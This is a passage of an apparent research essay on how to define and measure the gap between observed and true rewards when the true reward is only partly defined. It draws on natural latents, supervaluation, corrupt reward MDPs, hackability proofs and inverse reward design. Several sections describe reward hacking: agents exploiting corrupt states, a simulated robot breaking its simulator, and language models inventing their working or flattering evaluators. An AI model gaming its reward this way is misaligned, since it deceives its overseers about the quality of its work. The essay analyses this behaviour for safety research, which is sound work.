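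Now suppose that Bob's variable satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy. Given the value of Bob's variable, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But these are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So Bob's value determines Alice's.

The converse also holds. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent variable, since knowing $X_1$ accounts for whatever it shares with $X_2$, or he could use $X_2$ for the same reason. For Alice's guarantee to cover every variable Bob might choose, her variable must therefore be recoverable from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition. So if both agents' variables satisfy mediation, Alice has her guarantee exactly when her variable is a natural latent.

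This would solve the translation problem for a reward, because Bob can compute Alice's variable from his own with some function $g$ and then apply her reward to the result. De Blanc's maps were the closest fit a search could find between two models, whereas here $g$ is certain to exist.

### Two batches of coin flips

Real concepts rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow for error, measured in bits of entropy. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss, and 0 bits is certainty. If mediation fails by at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and redundancy by at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, someone who knows Bob's variable has at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty left about Alice's.

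Take a bag with equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. You draw a coin and flip it in two batches. Given the kind of coin, the batches are independent, so mediation is exact. Redundancy depends on how well a single batch identifies the coin:

| Flips in each batch | Uncertainty about the coin after one batch | Limit on the translation error |
|---|---|---|
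| 1 | 0.469 bits | 0.938 bits |
| 3 | 0.138 bits | 0.275 bits |
| 10 | 0.003 bits | 0.005 bits |

The limit is almost useless with one flip, because there was only 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin to begin with. With ten flips, any agent whose latent variable explains why the two batches are similar must in effect know which kind of coin it is, whatever it calls the two kinds.

Wentworth and Lorell's example uses a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats the process. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first batch's majority is 0.058 bits, so the theorem limits the translation error to about 0.12 bits. Someone who knows the bias can therefore nearly always recover Carol's majority. Carol can't recover the bias from the majority, which satisfies redundancy but not mediation.

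Nearly all of that 0.058 bits comes from coins with a bias close to one half. This matters for a reward because the limit is an average over the coins Carol expects to meet. An agent rewarded for finding coins that favour heads might seek out these borderline coins, and then the average would be a poor guide to the coins it found.

The guarantee also covers only the parts of the world on which the two agents agree. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to make their concepts survive a change of theory, as long as the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world and the new one accounts for everything those parts have in common. This test is useful for old cases, but the four-cell and five-cell corridors predict different sensor readings for the same walk, and the problem began at the cell where they differed.

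### Diamonds, fair pay and finished work

"Diamond" satisfies redundancy well, because either half of a broken stone is enough to identify it as diamond. It doesn't quite satisfy mediation, because two pieces of one stone also tend to share its colour and its mixture of isotopes, so the natural latent is a fuller description of the stone. But redundancy is enough for Bob to recover Alice's concept, because an agent that can explain why the two pieces are alike must have the information it needs to recognise diamond.

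The isotopes can also be measured in either piece, so "six protons" and "stable carbon" both carry over to the new model. The theorem doesn't determine which of them the designers were using. An agent can therefore have every concept its designers could have meant and still have no way to tell which one the reward refers to.

"Fair" does much worse. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the hourly pay of two people who do the same job, and suppose that fair pay means equal pay. You can't tell from one person's pay whether the arrangement is fair, so redundancy fails. If you know that it is fair, you can work out one person's pay exactly from the other's, so mediation fails too.

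"Finished to the user's satisfaction" has a similar problem. One wrong figure can make a tax return wrong, so no single page shows that the whole return is right. The user's reaction isn't reliable evidence either, because they may be satisfied today and angry later when the tax office contacts them about an error.

Different observations might give a better result. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the verdicts of two experienced arbitrators, "fair" could nearly satisfy both conditions in ordinary disputes. But the latent variable would then be whatever makes arbitrators agree. Redundancy would fail in disputes where they disagree, and those are the disputes in which a designer most needs an answer.

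If a concept fails the conditions, Alice has no guarantee that it will translate into every model Bob might have, but it may still translate into the one he has. A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing, including many accounts of pay disputes, may well have a usable concept of fairness from that training alone.

Nobody has checked many such concepts carefully. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), a post by someone studying this work, observes that Wentworth and Lorell repeatedly discuss gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, but very rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness. The post proposes test cases ranging from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. One commenter suggested adding "chair", and worried that chairs have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them.

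Another commenter proposed "honesty". An ant trap tricks ants into carrying poison home as food, yet few people would call the person who set it dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ourselves as communicating with ants. The commenter feared that a superintelligent AI might regard people in much the same way. A third commenter thought that words like "honesty" imply approval, which would make an ambush in a just war at most a borderline case of dishonesty. If so, two agents could agree on every fact about the ambush and still disagree about whether it was dishonest.

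### What trained networks have in common

Wentworth and Lorell think convergence is common in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the relevant concepts, and researchers have found apparently human concepts inside neural networks. They also cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and train on more data, even if one network has seen only pictures and another only text.

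A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, and similar inputs get similar lists. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture–caption pair, they found the ten pictures nearest to the picture in a vision model and the ten captions nearest to the caption in a language model, then counted the pairs that appeared in both sets. The overlap tended to be larger for more capable language models.

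The scores were modest, though. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 for one pair of models on this set. That is about 1.35 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 shared neighbours by chance. When the researchers enlarged the set to 15 million pictures, the overlap fell to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement as the set grew.

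Koepke and colleagues attribute this to the lack of good matches in a small set. If the set contains only two cars, both models will pick one as the other's neighbour. In a huge set, the vision model finds a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that the improvement seen with more capable language models levels off among recent ones.

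Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether some of the apparent convergence was an artefact of network size. Larger networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers and have more layers to compare, and both can raise similarity scores by chance. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions and measured how much similarity remained. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and one common measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation with neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which things are close together, but not on how far apart things are.

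*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two differences, because the measures differ in what they compare as well as in how local they are. It instead uses the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs in each model, and finds convergence there too. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) calculate in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the links two models share join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one.

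Shi and colleagues also question both of the main criticisms. They attribute at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found to a stricter test, because the ten nearest of 15 million pictures are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. They also show that Gröger and colleagues' correction can destroy a trend when applied to the best match among many layers. For one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85, but the trend kept its direction when they compared layers chosen in advance. They regard overall convergence as an open question.

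There is good evidence that separately trained networks agree about broad categories, but much less that they agree about details. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to. Broad agreement is enough for a reward to distinguish a diamond from a fish. But the diamond lodged in a rock and the red, furred cube are close to a category boundary, and two models can agree about all their nearest neighbours and still put the boundary in different places.

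These experiments have two further limits. The pictures and captions come from people, who chose what to photograph and how to describe it, so networks trained on them may have picked up human categories that a model built from other data would lack. The experiments also compare networks that recognise pictures or process text, but an agent needs a model that predicts what its actions will do. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), little research on convergence has examined such models.

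*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similarity between two networks can't by itself establish what either network's representations are about, and that some of the similarity may reflect accidental correlations. For example, two networks trained on images of faces with the word "HAPPY" written on them could agree perfectly because both had learned to detect the word.

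### Concepts that people lacked

People may be able to learn concepts that a machine has and they lack. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They searched the network for patterns that influenced its choice of moves, and kept those that another network could learn from examples and that human games didn't represent well. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and all four did better on a new set of positions. The sample was small and some of the improvement may have come from practice, but the result suggests that human experts can learn at least some of a machine's concepts.

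Chess is a favourable case because AlphaZero and the grandmasters used the same definition of winning. The rules define checkmate by the positions of the pieces, so no new idea about strategy can make it unclear. The makers of the diamond machine could learn about isotopes from it, as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, but that wouldn't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond.

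## Measuring the gap when the true reward is only partly defined

The makers of the diamond machine have two versions of their reward, one that counts a carbon-14 diamond and one that doesn't. Each version assigns a number to every situation and is compatible with everything the makers said, meant and decided. We call such a version an admissible reading of the true reward. Because the readings usually agree in ordinary situations, we can calculate the gap between observed and true reward on each reading and see what the results have in common, rather than just calling the gap undefined.

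Admissible readings differ from natural refactorings. The photo sorter that learned from black cats and white dogs had two natural refactorings of its labels, but only one was an admissible reading, because its trainers meant cats.

### Truth on every reading

The method comes from the philosophy of language. Kit Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning and illustrates it with an invented word. A number is "nice" if it is greater than 15, and not nice if it is less than 13. The definition doesn't cover 13, 14 and 15, so "14 is nice" is neither true nor false. Someone could decide whether each of these three numbers is nice, and this would extend the word's meaning without changing it.

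A partly defined word can be made precise in several ways, and Fine calls a way admissible if it respects what the word already means. On his account, a sentence is true if it is true on every complete, admissible way of making its words precise, and false if it is false on every one. Philosophers call this supervaluation. Field treats Newton's "mass" similarly, with rest mass and relativistic mass as the two ways of making the word precise.

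Fine shows why we can't use the simpler method of giving every undecided sentence a third value, "indefinite", and calculating with that. His example is a blob whose colour is on the border between pink and red, and whose size is on the border of being small. "The blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are all indefinite. "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite too, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because wherever you draw the line between the colours, the blob can't be on both sides of it. Both sentences join two indefinite parts with "and", so the third value alone can't distinguish them. Fine calls such links between undecided sentences penumbral connections, and rewards have them too.

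Fine was writing about language, and Everitt and colleagues assume a single true reward. Applying supervaluation to the gap is a new construction here, which neither of them proposes. Let $D$ be the set of admissible readings. The gap in a state $s$ is then a set of numbers, one for each reading:

$$\Delta_D(s) = \{\hat{R}(s) - \dot{R}(s) : \dot{R} \in D\}.$$

A claim about the gap is determinately true if it holds on every reading, determinately false if it fails on every reading, and unsettled otherwise. A state is a clear case if every reading gives it the same true reward.

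### Two kinds of diamond

In the earlier goal-area example, the reward is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks. A camera supplies the observed reward by counting every sparkling object as a diamond. Ordinary diamond has a cubic crystal structure. In a rarer, hexagonal form, each carbon atom also bonds to four others, but the layers stack differently. If the designers had never heard of the hexagonal form, the reward would have two admissible readings. One counts only cubic diamonds and treats hexagonal ones as neither diamonds nor rocks, while the other counts both kinds as diamonds.

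| In the goal area | Observed reward | True reward, cubic only | True reward, both kinds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cubic, 2 hexagonal, 1 painted rock | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 or 2 |
| 3 cubic, 2 hexagonal | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 or 0 |
| 3 cubic | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In the first row, the observed reward is certainly too high, but nothing determines whether by 4 or by 2. In the second row, nothing determines whether the observed reward is wrong at all. The third row is a clear case with no gap.

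The true reward in the first row is 2 or 4 but never 3. The two hexagonal stones have the same structure, so no admissible reading counts one without the other. Because of this penumbral connection, the calculation has to apply one reading to the whole situation before moving on to the next. The same goes for sums over time. If the second load stays in the goal area for ten steps, its gaps add up to 20 or 0, never to a value in between.

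Keeping each reading fixed also lets the outcome definition of tampering, which compares the gap an agent produces with the gap under a baseline, give a verdict in some cases. Suppose the baseline delivers the second load, and the agent delivers the same stones plus a painted rock. The gap is 2 or 0 for the baseline and 4 or 2 for the agent. The agent's gap is larger by exactly 2 on either reading, so the agent determinately tampers, even though 2 is a possible gap for both. If the baseline instead delivers 3 cubic diamonds and the agent adds only the 2 hexagonal ones, the agent's gap is larger on only one reading, so whether it tampers is unsettled.

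The two readings can also rank policies differently. A policy that delivers 4 cubic diamonds earns 4 on both readings, while one that delivers 3 cubic and 2 hexagonal diamonds earns 3 on the first and 5 on the second. This affects regret, the usual measure of an agent's performance, because regret is the amount by which the agent falls short of the best available policy. If these are the only two policies, delivering 4 cubic diamonds has a regret of 0 on the first reading and 1 on the second. Averaging the readings would make the policies tie at 4, although neither reading ranks them equally. The problem disappears if the agent can also deliver 4 cubic and 2 hexagonal diamonds, because neither of the other policies beats that one on either reading.

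### Where the set runs out

A set of gaps is informative only if the designers settled enough about the true reward. If nothing they said, meant or decided bears on a situation, any number is an admissible true reward there, so the gap could take any value.

It can also be unclear which readings are admissible. For example, it may be hard to tell whether the designers' words rule out a reading that counts a pebble with a thin film of diamond on it. The border between clear cases and the rest may itself be blurred, a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* compares to twilight, which separates day from night but has no clear beginning. In a later paper, Fine moved from supervaluation to treating vagueness as a feature of a whole range of cases instead of a single case.

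Other philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. If they are right, exactly one reading is correct, and the set of gaps reflects only our ignorance of which gap is the real one. The calculations would be the same, since nobody could find out.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The corruption function in a corrupt reward MDP takes the true reward as input, so it is undefined wherever the true reward is undefined. Each admissible reading of the true reward fills in the missing values and gives a complete model. A partly defined reward therefore gives a set of corrupt reward MDPs with the same states, actions and observed rewards but different true rewards.

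Everitt and colleagues also work with sets of corrupt reward MDPs, but use them to represent the agent's uncertainty. Their no-free-lunch theorem assumes that the agent has no information about how observed and true reward are related, so every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Any agent's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where the true reward of every state is 1 minus its original value. The corruption function is also changed so that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, and therefore behaves the same way. Each state's two true rewards add up to 1, so over 100 steps the agent's total true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100.

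Suppose the best policy in the first world earns 90 and the worst earns 10. In the mirror world the first policy earns 10 and the second earns 90, so the best total is again 90. An agent that earns 70 in the first world earns 30 in the mirror world, so its regrets are 20 and 60. Any agent's two regrets add up to 80, so at least one of them is 40 or more. The factor of one half comes from comparing this 40 with the worst agent's regret, which is 80.

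This means that distrusting the shower doesn't by itself help the robot whose reward sensor short-circuits there. The robot could bake cakes instead, but perhaps the reward for cakes is the corrupt one and the high reward in the shower is accurate.

The robot's true reward is defined, but the robot can't learn it. Only one of the two worlds is real, and a reliable supervisor would give different answers in each, so its answers could tell the robot which one is real. The two readings of "diamond", however, describe the same stones in the same world, so even a supervisor who knew everything about that world would have no further facts to report that could settle which reading is right.

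The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a matching distinction between relative and absolute borderline cases. If you can't tell by looking whether a boy is obese, but his body mass index could settle it, he is a borderline case only relative to looking. He is an absolute borderline case if no method of inquiry could settle it. An unlearnable reward is like a relative case where the method that would settle the question is unavailable.

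The theorem's arithmetic still applies to two readings of the reward. With the two loads of diamonds, the agent's regrets on the two readings always add up to 1, and if it tosses a coin, its expected regret is ½ on each. But the agent actually loses reward in one of the mirror worlds, whereas with the diamonds neither regret is the real one unless somebody decides which reading counts.

### How many states are corrupt

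To get positive results, Everitt and colleagues limit the corruption. They assume that the observed reward is always right in a set of safe states, such as the laboratory where the designers built the agent, and that at most $q$ of the remaining states are corrupt.

The second assumption loses its meaning when readings disagree about which states are corrupt. Suppose a world has 1,000 states, none of them safe. Painted rocks inflate the observed reward in 2 states, and in another 300 the only doubtful objects are hexagonal diamonds that the camera counts. Then 302 states are corrupt on the cubic-only reading and 2 are corrupt on the reading that includes hexagonal diamonds, so "at most ten states are corrupt" is neither true nor false.

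This matters to any agent whose design depends on $q$. One such design is quantilisation, in which the agent explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. It avoids the single best-looking state, which in the boat race and the shower was the corrupt one. Everitt and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and high rewards are common enough, the agent's average regret per step is at most

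$$1 - \Big(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\Big)^2,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and the threshold is $1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}$. (Scale the diamond rewards down to fit this range.)

| Reading | Corrupt states | Threshold | Limit on regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds count | 2 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Only cubic counts | 302 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

A cautious designer can use the larger count. If the other assumptions hold on both readings, this guarantees a regret of at most 0.80 on both, but that is a very weak guarantee when the maximum is 1. The designer still has to choose even if the threshold is dropped. Everitt and colleagues also consider a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. They construct a set of worlds with at most two corrupt states in which the agent's regret still comes close to the maximum.

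The safe states hold up better because the designers can keep hexagonal diamonds out of the laboratory and check the camera against stones they have already classified. The guarantee that observed and true reward agree there then holds however the true reward is interpreted. But it now depends on both a working camera and the absence of doubtful objects, so it fails if someone brings in a hexagonal diamond, even if the camera works perfectly.

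Safe states can also provide information about other states. In one setting that Everitt and colleagues study, a supervisor in the laboratory gives careful judgements about situations elsewhere, and an agent can learn the whole true reward function if it can ask about every state from a safe one. The answer can be blank in this model if a state's reward isn't observable from where the agent is. A blank would also be accurate for the hexagonal stones, since any number the supervisor gave would be a new decision about the reward and not a report of it. If safe states are unavailable, the agent can take a majority vote among observations from more than $2q$ states, but this again requires knowing $q$.

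### Corruption that stands out

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, try to find the corrupt states without knowing in advance how many there are. They assume that the true reward changes gradually, so the true rewards of two states differ by no more than a distance between them that the designer supplies. A corrupt state then stands out as a spike, because its observed reward differs too much from those of its neighbours. Their algorithm removes states, starting with the one that violates this limit most, until no violations remain.

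The test used a board of 25 cells, where the true reward rises from 6 near the agent's starting corner to 10 at the goal. Two other corners show a reward of 11 but have a true reward of 6. A standard agent went to one of those corners and averaged a total true reward of 48. An agent that used the algorithm averaged 64, as much as one that could see the true reward, though it needed about 1.8 times as many episodes to learn.

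Once the agent has discarded a corner's observed reward, it can put limits on the true one. The top right corner is one step from a cell worth 7 beside it and a cell worth 6 below it, so it must be worth at least 6 and at most 7. This range reflects the agent's ignorance, since the corner's true reward is exactly 6 and a supervisor could say so. The load with two hexagonal diamonds also has more than one possible value, 3 or 5, but in that case there is no hidden true reward that a supervisor could reveal.

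The method also can't discover which reading is right. To use it on the diamonds, a designer would have to say how far a hexagonal diamond is from a cubic one, and that choice would settle the question the designers had left open. If the designer puts them very close together, the two must have nearly the same true reward, which rules out the cubic-only reading.

### Rewards that reverse a ranking

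Some definitions don't measure a gap and compare only how two rewards rank policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected totals that a policy $\pi$ earns under two rewards. The rewards are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

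Usually one of the two rewards is the observed reward, which the paper calls the proxy, and the other is the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. An observed reward that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen never reverses the true ranking. If it counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, although the true reward for those two is higher.

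The ranking of two loads can be settled even if their exact true rewards aren't. A load of 3 cubic and 2 hexagonal diamonds is better than 2 cubic diamonds on both readings, but whether it is better than 4 cubic diamonds depends on the reading. The camera's reward is higher for the mixed load than for the 4 cubic diamonds, so whether it reverses the true ranking also depends on the reading. The camera's reward is certainly hackable, though, because adding a painted rock to 3 cubic diamonds raises the observed reward from 3 to 4 and lowers the true reward from 3 to 2 on both readings.

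Skalse and colleagues prove that hackability is very hard to avoid if the agent may choose its actions at random with any probabilities. In that case, two rewards that never rank any pair of policies in opposite orders must rank all policies identically, unless one of them values every policy the same. This is because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two sets of weights rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour raises one total and lowers the other.

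Suppose a partly defined reward has two admissible readings that rank policies differently, and neither values all policies the same. By this result, an observed reward that isn't constant can share its ranking with at most one of them, so it is hackable on the other. A constant reward is unhackable on every reading, but it gives the agent no guidance.

An unhackable observed reward is easier to find if the agent has only a few fixed policies. Skalse and colleagues show that for any reward on a finite set of policies, there is another reward that is unhackable with respect to it and neither constant nor equivalent to it. Suppose the agent can deliver 4 cubic diamonds, the mixed load or 2 cubic diamonds. An observed reward of 4 for each of the first two and 2 for the last is unhackable on both readings, because it treats the two disputed policies as equal. But if the agent can mix policies,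 it could deliver the mixed load nine times out of ten and the 2 cubic diamonds otherwise. Its expected observed reward would then be 3.8, less than the 4 for delivering 4 cubic diamonds. On the reading that counts both kinds, its expected true reward would be 4.7, more than the 4 for delivering 4 cubic diamonds, so the observed and true rewards would rank these two policies in opposite orders.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a 2026 paper discussed below, corrects the result about finite sets by adding a condition that excludes a few special cases. In one of these, the agent has only two policies. If one delivers the 4 cubic diamonds and the other delivers the mixed load, any observed reward that isn't constant must rank one above the other, which contradicts one of the readings.

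Hackability is a strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues admit and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeats. A reward counts as hackable if it reverses the true ranking of a single pair of policies, even if no agent would ever find them. For example, an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that its observed reward would rank that policy badly. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring pairs whose true values differ by less than some tolerance. If the true reward has several readings, the designers could ignore a pair when the difference is below the tolerance on every reading.

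### World models that reverse a ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the same idea to errors in an agent's predictions. It keeps the reward fixed and compares two transition models, such as the agent's and the real one. The models are exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one is better under the first model and the other is better under the second. If the agent can randomise freely, any two models that rank policies differently are exploitable, unless one of them gives every policy the same value.

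The proof for rewards doesn't work here, because a policy's total isn't a weighted sum of transition probabilities. The new proof uses the direction in which a small policy change improves the total most. If the two models' directions always match, the models rank all policies the same way. Otherwise, some small change improves the total in one model and worsens it in the other.

Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also derives a horizon within which no reversal can exceed $\varepsilon$ in both models. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the agent's predictions, measured as the greatest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states. With rewards between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

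$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For a tolerance of 1 and an error of 1%, $H$ is 11, which roughly means the agent can safely plan 11 steps ahead. If the error is 4%, $H$ drops to 6.

This definition assumes a single reward, which avoids disputes about the true one, and it requires both models to have the same states and actions. It can describe a robot that is wrong about how slippery the floor is, but it can't compare the four-cell corridor with the five-cell one, because a policy for four cells doesn't specify an action for the fifth. Someone would first have to rewrite the old model in terms of the new cells and choose a reading of the reward. The result could depend on that choice, since two readings may assign value to different cells.

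### How agents reach unsettled states

The ambiguity in the designers' word "diamond" would not matter much if agents seldom encountered hexagonal diamonds, but an agent may be able to make some.

Agents that optimise strongly may do this more often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people don't develop a word's criteria where they see no need for a decision, so we should expect borderline cases in unfamiliar situations. The harder an agent searches for reward, the more unfamiliar situations it is likely to try. If the observed reward is the same for cubic and hexagonal stones, it gives the agent no reason to stay with the familiar kind.

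Learned world models may add to this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that these models are least certain where data is scarce, and that researchers have described policies as exploiting these regions. Designers have probably also thought little about such regions, though scarce data alone doesn't make a reward unsettled.

On the other hand, the agent optimises for high observed reward, not for unsettled states as such. If hexagonal diamonds are harder to make than cubic ones, the camera's reward will lead it to make cubic ones. Whether optimisation leads to unsettled states therefore depends on how easily the agent can get high observed reward there.

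In experiments, strong optimisation has produced large gaps and strange behaviour. Skalse and colleagues describe work by Ibarz and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues in which the observed and true rewards rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the observed reward kept rising. Pan and colleagues found reward hacking in five of their nine settings. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, a simulated running robot learned to cartwheel in a way that earned so much more reward than previous methods that it broke the simulator.

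*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys similar behaviour in language models. Training can exaggerate features that an evaluator favours, such as length or a deferential style. It can also exploit differences between answers that the evaluator doesn't detect. For example, if the evaluator checks only the final answer, a model that guesses correctly and invents its working scores as well as one that reasons carefully. If the designers never decided whether invented working is acceptable, the true reward for that answer may be undefined.

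These findings support the idea that optimisation leads agents away from what their designers intended, but they are weaker evidence about rewards that are only partly defined. When experimenters program the true reward themselves, it gives a value to every state in the simulator, however strange. A more direct test would program two interpretations of the true reward that agree on ordinary states and differ on unusual ones, train agents on an observed reward for different lengths of time, and count how often each agent ends up in a state where the interpretations disagree. The test should also vary how easily agents can reach those states, to separate the effect of ease of access from that of stronger optimisation.

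## Acting only where the reward is clear

An agent that never makes or collects a hexagonal diamond doesn't need to know what one is worth. If the clear cases offer enough ways to earn reward, the designers could leave the true reward undefined in the unclear cases and build an agent that avoids them. Such an agent has to recognize unclear cases and plan around them. Researchers have made more progress on the planning than on the recognition.

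### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer called Alice who builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. She doesn't think about lava, so her reward gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into any lava it meets.

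The proposed remedy is for the robot to treat Alice's stated reward as evidence about what she wants, not as the definition of it. She chose that reward because it produced good behaviour in the places she had in mind. Another reward that would have produced the same behaviour there is just as likely to be the true one.

In their model, a route $\xi$ has a list of feature counts $n(\xi)$, such as how many cells of dirt, grass and lava it crosses. A reward is a list of weights $w$, one for each feature, and the route is worth $w \cdot n(\xi)$. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote and $w^*$ the true ones. Let $\tilde n$ be the average counts for the routes that the robot takes in the training environment if it follows $\tilde w$. The model assumes that Alice is more likely to write rewards that lead to truly good routes:

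$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde n).$$

The number $\beta$ represents how good she is at designing rewards. At $\beta = 0$ she picks one at random. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate for the true reward after seeing what she wrote:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde n)}{Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*).$$

$P(w^*)$ is the prior, and $Z(w^*)$ adds up the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

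For example, a training environment might offer a dirt path of six cells and a shortcut over four cells of grass. Alice writes −1 for each cell of dirt and −2 for each cell of grass, so the robot takes the path, for a total reward of −6 rather than −8. If she had written −1 for both, it would have taken the shortcut. If these are the only two rewards she might have written or meant, and the robot initially considers them equally likely, then with $\beta = 1$ the probability that she really wants it to avoid grass is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. With $\beta = 2$ it is 98%.

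But no route in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava count is zero whatever reward Alice writes. The weight on lava is therefore multiplied by zero everywhere in the formula, including in $Z$. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the 0 that Alice implicitly gave lava leaves the robot exactly as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

### Planning for the worst candidate

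The robot still has to decide how to act under this uncertainty. Suppose it thinks a lava cell is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. It can cross two dirt cells and two lava cells, or take a detour across eight dirt cells.

| Value of a lava cell | Route over lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −22 | −8 |
| 0 (as Alice wrote) | −2 | −8 |
| +10 | 18 | −8 |
| Average | −2 | −8 |
| Worst case | −22 | −8 |

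If the robot maximises the average reward across the candidate reward functions, it drives over the lava, because this is the same as planning with a single, averaged reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it sample candidates from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst-case reward, which here is the detour.

They try two versions of the worst case. The robot can find the worst candidate for the whole route, or the worst candidate for each step separately. Suppose one candidate assigns +10 to one unfamiliar terrain and −10 to another, and a second candidate does the reverse. A route that crosses one cell of each terrain is worth 0 on both candidates, but the step-by-step method scores it at −20. Although that method breaks the rule that a calculation should apply one reading to the whole situation, it worked better in their trials, probably because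 the sample is finite. It only needs each terrain's worst value to appear somewhere in the sample, whereas the whole-route method needs one candidate that contains all of them.

The worst case also depends on what the robot compares a route with. Four cubic diamonds are worth 4 on both readings of "diamond", while the load of 3 cubic and 2 hexagonal ones is worth 3 or 5, depending on the reading. Measured from zero, the cubic load has the better worst case, 4 against 3. Measured from the mixed load, the cubic load is worth +1 or −1, so its worst case is −1, which is below the mixed load's score of 0 against itself. A cautious agent will stay with whichever option its designers chose as the standard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several standards and got the best results with the average feature counts from training, though they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.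 That standard would favour the cubic load if the designers had trained the agent only on cubic diamonds.

### Lavaland and later versions

The 2017 experiments used a gridworld called Lavaland and counted how often a robot drove onto lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. In the easiest version, the robot had a sensor for each terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sets of sensors that always agreed in training, but lava looked like grass to one set and like the target to the other. As in the rubes and bleggs problem, features that matched in training no longer matched outside it. The robot that took its reward literally could drive onto lava in both versions, while the robot that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. When it had two sets of sensors, the second robot went to a target on which both sets agreed.

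A harder version had no sensor for lava, only 50 raw measurements that varied with the terrain. The stated reward came from 1,000 labelled samples of dirt, grass and target. When the reward was a weighted sum of the raw measurements, the method did about as well as in the easy versions. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the method could account for uncertainty about it.

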